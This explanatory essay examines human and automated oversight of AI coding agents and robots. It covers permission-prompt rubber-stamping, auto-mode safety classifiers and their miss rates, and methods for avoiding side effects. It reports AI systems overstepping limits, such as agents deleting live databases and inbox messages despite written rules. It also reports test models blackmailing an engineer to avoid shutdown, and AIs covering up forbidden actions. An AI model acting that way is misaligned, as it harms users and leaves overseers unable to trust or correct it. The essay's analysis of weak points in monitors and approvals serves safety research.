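Users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all prompts.

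Users let agents run without approval more often as they gain experience. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let the agent run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, The Decoder reports. The share passed 40% among users with about 750 sessions, but experienced users also interrupted the agent more often (about 9%, up from 5%), according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. These users seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and correcting it. Anthropic cautions, in text reprinted by The Greek Courier (2026), that some of them may just be adjusting the default settings to their taste.

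Independent studies are smaller and rely mostly on self-reports. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them.

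### Habitual approval and correct approval

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex. That may be true, but the rate alone isn't proof, because most commands are harmless and should be approved. If 10 of an agent's 1,000 requests were for harmful actions, a user who judged every request correctly would still approve 99% of them.

| Supervisor | Harmful actions refused | Harmless actions refused | Approval rate |
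|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every action correctly | 10 | 0 | 99% |
| Catches all harm but is overcautious | 10 | 20 | 97% |
| Refuses whatever looks unfamiliar | 1 | 29 | 97% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The second and third supervisors have the same approval rate, but one approves nine harmful actions and the other approves none. The best supervisor approves more often than either. A team has to know which actions were harmful to tell the supervisors apart.

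Anthropic did this in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who thought they were taking part in a general coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, but nothing dangerous would run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. At that rate, a supervisor would stop one or two of the ten harmful actions in the example. People may be more careful with their own projects than in a test environment, but this result is much better evidence of poor review than the approval rate is.

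Fatigue only partly explains why testers approved dangerous commands. They approved about 83% of them early in a session and about 95% after 50 or more prompts. If the test reflects ordinary use, asking less often would at best bring approvals back down to about 83%, unless the prompts also became easier to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points to both problems, frequent prompts and prompts that are hard to judge. User review contributed to 105 of its 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

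People did better in a study by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, which recruited participants from outside the software industry. One group of 34 approved or refused each of 18 actions by a simulated personal assistant. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants refused these 59.6% of the time. Any of three differences from Anthropic's experiment could explain the better result: the prompts described each action in plain language, including any amount or recipient; unrequested actions came up often; and the subject was less technical.

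In Yan's study, 30 of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked for the call. These approvals weren't mistakes, because a call that the user welcomes is not a negative side effect. Only 12 participants let the assistant read their private messages.

### Twice the output, no more reversals

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that aimed to double its output with AI. Developers there submit each change as a pull request, which a reviewer normally checks before it becomes part of the product. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average active developer went from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month, and the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, which suggests that overload alone does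 not ruin human review.

However, the reviewers didn't maintain the same standard as their work doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share that an AI program reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The lack of a visible jump in reversals is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it doesn't show that overloaded people review well.

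Reversals are also a narrow measure. He and colleagues acknowledge that reversals miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Somebody has to notice a fault before reversing a change, and fewer people were looking. The number of reversals can also grow while their share of pull requests stays flat. He and colleagues estimate that reversals per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level, while all pull requests rose to 1.8 times. Side effects may not appear in the figure at all, because nobody has a reason to reverse a good change even if the agent deleted a database while working on it.

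### What the agent learns from an answer

The box-pushing robot's forest generalises from every objection. But if a user refuses to let a software agent delete a folder of old reports, what the agent does with that refusal depends on where the program stores it.

| Where the answer goes | Same action next week | Similar action in another project | Can the program enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time answer | Agent asks again | Agent asks again | Yes, for this action |
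| Saved rule | Blocked | Blocked if the rule's wording covers it | Yes |
| Written instruction in memory | Probably avoided | Avoided if the model applies the instruction there | No |
| Retraining | Probably avoided | Probably avoided, for every user | No |

A one-time refusal can be ambiguous even for the task at hand. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests during a debugging session. The agent stopped asking and tried other methods, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still within the limits. Similarly, a robot told "not north" is free to go east, but its owner may have meant "stay off the rug". Salerno and colleagues recommend separate ways to refuse a single action and to rule out a whole approach.

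Saved rules usually match the wording of a command, and many are far too broad. Some Claude Code users have allowed all commands that start a Python program, which in practice permits almost anything. The system in *Options, Not Clicks* limits each "Always Allow" to a stated boundary, whereas the comparison version allowed unrestricted use of the tool. But even a narrowly worded rule can be unsafe. Grigorev's command removed the live site, though it would have removed only duplicates if run before the state file changed. A rule saved before the change would still have allowed the command afterwards because, like a robot without its surface feature, it couldn't detect the difference.

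Yan tested rules about consequences instead. Before the simulated day, 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions through prompts. They then approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions they were asked about. Overall, 60% of unrequested actions went ahead, compared with 40% in the group that decided every action separately. The "never" rules blocked all 31 unrequested actions they covered. The comparison isn't fully randomised, because Yan extended recruitment for the group with rules after the initial random assignment.

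The language model reads a written instruction from a file or memory when it starts work. Unlike a saved rule, the instruction can be applied to cases nobody listed, but nothing forces the model to follow it. After the deletion at PocketOS, Crane asked the agent to explain, and it listed the written safety rules it had broken. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting" and then watched it delete messages from her inbox.

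*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) compares written instructions with a program that learns from approvals and refusals. The agent, also called Hedwig, scores each proposed action on 13 features, such as the size of the change and how often the developer has refused similar ones. Depending on the score, it acts silently, acts and lists the action in a summary, or asks for permission. This is the closest of these methods to a learned penalty function, although it learns separately for each project. The program enforces hard rules outside the language model, so the model can't override them.

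In a small test with simulated developers, Claude Code, given written instructions from a cautious developer, checked in on two of the four changes that required it. Hedwig checked in on all four, plus two that didn't need it. With a permissive developer, Hedwig asked four unnecessary questions and Claude Code asked none. Each run had only 11 operations, and another language model decided which ones required a check-in, so the test illustrates the trade-off between missed check-ins and unnecessary ones but is not enough to establish its size.

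Hedwig's test setup also shows how easily a program can misinterpret approval. It classified simulated developers as wanting fewer check-ins if they approved at least 90% of actions. Claude Code's users approve 97% on average, and the perfect supervisor in the example approves 99%, so nearly everyone would meet this threshold whether or not they read the prompts. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect habit or a deadline rather than a preference. A safer program would reduce check-ins only for users who also refuse dangerous actions that a team includes as a test.

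Retraining on users' answers would apply them most widely, because it changes the model that everyone uses. It would also spread one user's tastes and mistakes to everyone else. If a developer trained a model on the answers from Anthropic's experiment, 86% of the labels on dangerous commands would be wrong. Asking more testers similar to these would not help, since most of them would make the same mistake.

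### What each remedy saves and misses

Agents can prompt less often by asking only about actions that nobody can undo. Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most prompts with automatic checks, lets the agent edit files inside the project freely because the user can review the edits through version control, a record of earlier versions. People may also pay more attention to the prompts that remain. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

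But the program must correctly identify which actions can be undone. Grigorev thought he could recover any deletion from his nightly backups, but the backups disappeared along with the database. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts state whether and how an action can be reversed. A filter that checks only for deletions would also miss an agent reading private messages, which can't be undone even though it changes no files.

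Another remedy is to have users approve a plan in advance, which replaces dozens of small decisions with one larger one. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of single actions. They evidently engage more with plans, although they may reject some only because they want a different design. Shukla and colleagues surveyed 21 engineers, 11 of whom preferred check-ins at key milestones.

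A plan can't cover what changes after approval. Grigorev's instruction to delete the duplicates was sound when he gave it. An agent could attach a list of everything its plan may change, much as the agent in Zhang and colleagues' work lists the features it needs permission to alter. If the agent also asked again as soon as the list grew, Grigorev would have seen his live database on the list.

Automatic classifiers save the most attention. In auto mode, a language model compares each remaining action with the user's messages and a set of rules. A quick first check errs towards blocking, and a slower second check reviews whatever the first flagged. In Anthropic's tests, the first check alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and let through 6.6% of harmful ones. Adding the second check reduced wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised the share of harmful actions let through to 17%. In the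 example with 1,000 prompts, the two checks together would block about four harmless actions and catch about eight of the ten harmful ones.

The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a pull request has not authorised it to overwrite the commit history.

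The classifier did much better than the testers on the same dangerous commands. It blocked 937 of the 1,053, and the testers caught only six of the 116 it missed. Adding a second check by these testers would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. Anthropic was also testing its own product. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

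The classifier's effect also depends on what happens after it flags an action. In another of Yan's groups, a model flagged all seven unrequested actions and passed them to users, who approved 46% of them. Claude Code instead returns the refusal to the agent, which looks for a safer way to do the task. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the program resumes asking the user.

Isolated workspaces, or sandboxes, and independent backups limit the damage even when the agent, the classifier and the user are all wrong, though a backup cannot undo a sent message. An agent in a sandbox cannot reach anything outside it, so it can work there without prompts. Anthropic notes that each new capability needs configuring, and that tasks that require the network or the rest of the computer break the isolation. A sandbox also protects little if its boundary is too wide. One of Salerno and colleagues'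 interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and it changed others as well.

Grigorev chose this kind of protection after his loss. He moved the new site into a separate Terraform project, turned on deletion protection and set up a nightly copy of the data that doesn't depend on the database. For larger systems, he thinks the agent should have no access to live data. Either measure would leave fewer actions to ask about, so the remaining prompts could specify which database the command will delete, what it holds and where the last independent backup is.

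## Ways to need less human feedback

Grigorev's deletion protection changed his agent's surroundings so that the same mistake would do less damage, but it didn't teach the agent anything. The owner of the box-pushing robot can do much the same by rolling up the rug. Other alternatives to feedback are to let the robot practise in a simulator, penalise it for changing things in general, or have an AI model answer in the owner's place. All of these reduce the number of answers the owner has to give, but somebody still has to supply some knowledge about the harm.

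### Changing the surroundings

Saisubramanian and colleagues call the first option environment shaping. The robot learns nothing about side effects. Instead a designer, who is usually the owner and not the engineer who built the robot, picks a change from a fixed list, such as moving a vase or laying a protective sheet. The start and goal of the task stay the same. The designer's utility for a change is

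*U* = harm before the change − harm after the change − cost of the change,

with the cost in the same units as the penalty for harm.

In the researchers' box-pushing tests, soiling the rug had a penalty of 5, removing the rug cost 0.4 per cell, and covering it with a sheet cost 0.2 per cell. Suppose the penalty applies to each cell the box crosses, the rug covers 12 cells, and the straight route crosses three of them. The harm is then 15 per trip. Removing the rug costs 4.8, which leaves a utility of 10.2, while covering it all costs 2.4 and leaves 12.6. Covering only the three cells on the route would cost less, but the robot in these tests slid to the right on one move in ten and could end up on bare rug. A full sheet works for every route the slack allows. Saisubramanian and colleagues call this robust shaping. The designer can also spread the cost over many trips, so a change that isn't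 worth making for one delivery may be worth making for a hundred.

The designer and the robot take turns:

1. The robot plans its task on a map of the room and gives the designer some sample trips.
2. The designer estimates the harm on those trips and stops if it is tolerable.
3. Otherwise, the designer picks the untried change with the highest utility, or stops if no change is worth its cost.
4. The robot plans again on the changed map. If it can't finish the task within its slack, the designer drops the change.
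5. They return to step 2, and at the end the designer keeps the arrangement with the least harm.

The robot has to replan after a change because the change can alter its route. For example, if the rug is blocked off, the robot might move the box past the vase instead. The robot and the supervisor can do all this on the map, so nobody has to move furniture until the end.

Shaping the environment can remove side effects that no policy could avoid in the original room. For example, if the rug covers the whole floor, the agent has to cross it, but putting a sheet over the rug makes the agent's existing route harmless without adding steps.

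In the 2022 box-pushing tests, the designer chose from 24 changes and the robot had no slack. After at most five sample trips, the designer found a change that prevented the harm without altering the robot's route. Shaping also worked in rooms where harm had been unavoidable. A shortlist of three dissimilar changes did about as well as the full list and halved the number of changes the robot had to plan for.

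A robot that learned from up to 500 answers failed in the same rooms. But the researchers had given it no surface feature and no slack, so it couldn't recognise rug or take a detour. The comparison shows that shaping can work where feedback can't, but not which is better when both are possible.

In the driving test, the designer could fill potholes or lower speed limits, and each car had a slack of 25%. Trying every change prevented all harm after ten sample trips, while trying a shortlist of four only reduced it. In the utility formula, filling a pothole cost 2 and lowering the speed limit cost 0.5 per pothole. If both prevent the same harm, the formula scores the speed limit higher however many drivers have to slow down, and only the slack limits their delay. A city that used this method should add the delay to the cost of the change.

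One change to the environment can reduce side effects for many agents. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* includes a simulation with up to 300 cars, in which the designer added up the harm prevented for every car and subtracted the cost of the change once. With few cars, feedback sometimes did about as well as changing the environment, but every car needed its own answers. In the accompanying survey, 92.5% of respondents would install a sensor that slows a self-driving car at potholes, and about 62% were willing to pay $50 for it. However, the sensor changes the car, not the road, and installing one is much less work than filling potholes.

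The designer has to notice the harm, predict from a few trips where the robot will go, and have the skill and permission to make the change. In the experiments, a program with the correct penalties took the designer's place. A real owner may overlook a route or list the wrong changes. A permanent change can also interfere with the robot's next task or with another robot.

### Practising in a simulator

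A robot can also learn by trying actions and receiving a penalty whenever it does harm. Saisubramanian and colleagues tested robots that took a random action with a probability of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and otherwise followed their task policy. All three learned about equally well and, where harm was unavoidable, matched a robot that had asked a person for exact penalties. A hundred practice trips of ten moves each produce 1,000 labels, which would take a person nearly three hours at ten seconds each.

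However, somebody had to program the penalty into the simulator, and Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that a designer may get it wrong. More basically, a designer who can mark the rug as harmful in the simulator could give the same penalties directly to the robot's planner and skip the practice.

Practice in a simulator is worthwhile when the designer knows which outcome is bad but not which actions cause it. For example, the designer could set a penalty of 10 for a broken vase and use the simulator to find which turns, at which speeds, knock it over. The designer then judges only a few outcomes instead of thousands of moves. But the simulated vase has to behave realistically, and the simulator won't reveal a harm that nobody thought to include.

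Practising in the real room makes sense only if the harm is mild and somebody can undo it.

### Penalising change in general

An impact measure penalises an agent for changing its surroundings, without any information about which changes people mind. One such measure, relative reachability, depends on how easily the agent can still get from its current state *s* to any other state *x*. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) defines reachability as

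*R*(*s*; *x*) = max E[γᴺ],

where *N* is the number of steps from *s* to *x*, E is the average over chance events, and the maximum is over all policies. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already in *x*, close to 1 if it can get there quickly and 0 if it never can. The penalty is the average loss of reachability compared with a baseline, such as what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

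Suppose a vase is intact in half of all possible states. If the robot breaks it, those states become permanently unreachable, so with γ close to 1 the penalty is about 0.5, without anyone having to tell the robot that vases matter. But if the robot crushes a cardboard box that the owner was about to throw away, the penalty is also about 0.5. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that the method may penalise good side effects along with bad ones because it ignores human preferences. It can also be too lenient. If the robot can wash the rug, soiling it barely reduces reachability, although the owner may object to having a wet rug in the living room all afternoon.

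Attainable utility preservation instead penalises changes in the agent's ability to pursue other goals, called auxiliary goals. The penalty for an action is the average of

|*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, nothing)|,

where *Qᵢ* is the best result the agent could still achieve for auxiliary goal *i* after taking action *a* or doing nothing. If a goal rewards an intact vase, breaking the vase might lower this value from 0.9 to 0, for a penalty of 0.9. If the goal only rewards standing at the window, breaking the vase costs nothing. Improvements count as well, so the robot would incur a penalty for opening a door that makes the window easier to reach, even if the owner would be glad of the fresh air.

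Neither measure would protect the rug from the box-pushing robot. The robot's model records the type of surface in each cell but not whether the rug is clean. After the robot soils the rug, the model still contains the same reachable states and attainable goals, so both penalties are zero. Learning from feedback only requires the model to represent the condition that triggers the harm, but for an impact measure the model must represent the damage too. With an impact measure, an engineer also has to choose the penalty's baseline and weight, and the agent's behaviour is sensitive to the baseline.

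*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that researchers first tested impact measures on a handful of small, preset grids with one possible side effect each. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test, a set of game levels based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid come alive or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. No cell is born or dies next to the agent, so the agent can disrupt a moving pattern just by walking past, and the damage may then spread. According to *SafeLife 1.0*, impact measures needed more research before anyone could apply them to such large, changing worlds.

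*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied attainable utility preservation to four SafeLife tasks. To the researchers' surprise, their agent completed the tasks and avoided many side effects with a single randomly generated auxiliary goal. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) notes that the levels were too complex for the tables of values that had been enough in most earlier work. The result is good evidence that the method works beyond toy grids, but preserving patterns in a game can't show whether a measure would distinguish a treasured vase from a box of rubbish.

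### Inferring preferences from the initial state

According to Saisubramanian and colleagues, the method by Shah and colleagues (2019) assumes that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so it infers their preferences from the state in which the agent finds those surroundings. This addresses a weakness of impact measures, which treat all changes alike.

Suppose the robot finds an intact vase in a busy hallway. The vase might have a 95% chance of surviving this long if the family cares about it, and a 20% chance if they don't. Without asking them anything, a robot that initially considered both possibilities equally likely should now be 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20) = 83% sure that they care.

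The robot can't infer whether people value an object if it would look the same whether or not they did. A vase on a high shelf stays intact even if nobody values it, and a rug delivered this morning is clean in any household. The robot can also mistake neglect for preference. If it finds cobwebs in every corner, it may conclude that the owner wants to keep them. The method also replaces questions with assumptions, because an engineer has to estimate how long people have been acting in the room and what they could have changed. The robot could use the result to decide what to ask about first, since one question would establish whether the owner wants the cobwebs.

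### AI models as labellers

A vision model can recognise a rug in a photograph, and a language model can predict that a dirty box will leave marks on it. Such models could label thousands of moves that a person would otherwise have to judge, although the photograph doesn't show how much a particular owner would mind the marks.

In Yan's study of a simulated personal assistant, a model flagged every unrequested action, including an airport call that most people in another group had allowed. If a developer had trained the assistant on those flags, it would have learned not to make the call.

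As with the forest, a team should judge an AI labeller by the share of harmful moves it catches, not by its overall accuracy. If it catches 29 out of 29, the team can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 10% of harmful moves. If one move in a hundred is harmful, a person would have to label about 2,900 random moves to find 29 harmful ones, so it is better to stage them.

Checking only the moves that the labeller flags can save a lot of human time. Suppose 10 of 1,000 moves are harmful, and the labeller catches eight of them and wrongly flags 20 harmless ones. Checking these 28 moves takes a person about five minutes, instead of nearly three hours for all 1,000. But the two harmful moves that the labeller missed will enter the training data as safe.

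Adding a human check helps less if people and models miss the same things. In Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, testers caught only six of the 116 that the automatic classifier missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16.

A labeller can also share the faults of the model it is meant to correct. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Anthropic's Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They generated similar dilemmas and had a language model select about 10,000 responses in which the AI behaved well. Training on these reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Selecting responses with a preference model, which scores answers for use in training, worked even worse. The researchers believe this model, like Claude,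 was poor at judging what was appropriate in such situations.

AI feedback worked much better when the AI had a written standard to follow. In a later experiment, Claude compared each training response with the relevant part of its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and rewrote the response to follow it. Without this step, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%. People still had to write the constitution, but they didn't have to label each case.

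### Training on principles

Training an agent on written principles can reduce the number of individual judgements it needs from people. A person can explain once why the agent should find out what a command affects before running it, instead of naming each folder, backup or database it shouldn't delete. Kutasov and colleagues compared training on specific cases with training that put more weight on reasons. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour across three kinds of dilemma: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

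| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million | 3% |
| Larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

In the advice data, a user described an ethical problem and the AI helped them think it through, whereas in the test the AI itself had to act. Training on this data still worked as well as training on the largest set of test-like cases, with about a twenty-eighth of the text. The model trained on it also did best on a separate audit of misaligned behaviour.

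Direct training was less reliable outside the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on similar dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such dilemmas. A team that trains an agent on its own test cases can therefore lose its best warning of a problem without fixing the problem.

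Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Training on both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In another experiment, the benefits of training on constitutional documents persisted after later reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a related method that first teaches a model the content of its specification, which improves how it generalises from later alignment training.

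These results come mainly from Anthropic's smaller and mid-sized models, and the researchers say they don't fully understand why some of the methods work. They also found that a model's answers about Claude's beliefs differed from its answers about its own, so the training had not entirely changed how the model described itself.

Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, is more pessimistic, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Both accounts can be true, because training on reasons can generalise better than training on cases and still fail in situations that no one tested.

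Some narrower fixes do generalize. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, such as deception. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not trained for, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But people had already defined each problem in a public benchmark, which they can't do for a side effect nobody has noticed.

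Blackmail also differs from most side effects because the model in that test had all the facts it needed to recognise that blackmail was wrong. A principle such as "list what you are about to delete" might have saved Grigorev's site, but no principle would help an agent work out which of two databases is live if its files and instructions don't show the difference. Likewise, "leave no marks" can replace many separate objections only if the robot can predict which moves leave marks.

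### A rule for choosing

The choice depends first on whether anyone can undo the harm, then on whether someone can change the surroundings, and finally on whether the agent's model includes whatever triggers the harm.

| Can someone undo the harm? | Can someone change the surroundings? | Does the model include the trigger? | What to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Shaping or feedback, whichever costs less |
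| Yes | Yes | No | Shaping |
| Yes | No | Yes | Feedback, with AI labels if people check a sample |
| Yes | No | No | A new sensor or feature, then feedback |
| No | Yes | Yes or no | Shaping, before the agent starts work |
| No | No | Yes | A block on the action until someone permits it, with practice only in a simulator |
| No | No | No | Keeping the agent away until its model includes the trigger |

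An impact measure can give some protection before the first answers arrive, but only if the model records the damage as well as its trigger. For agents built on language models, training on principles can reduce the number of bad proposals, but the evidence is too mixed to justify removing the block on irreversible actions.

In the first row, a sheet for the rug costs $10, while answering the 298 random questions that would probably reveal a harm affecting 1% of the robot's state-action pairs takes about 50 minutes. The sheet is cheaper if the owner values their time at more than about $12 an hour. But it protects only the rug, and the questions might also have revealed that the robot scratches the door.
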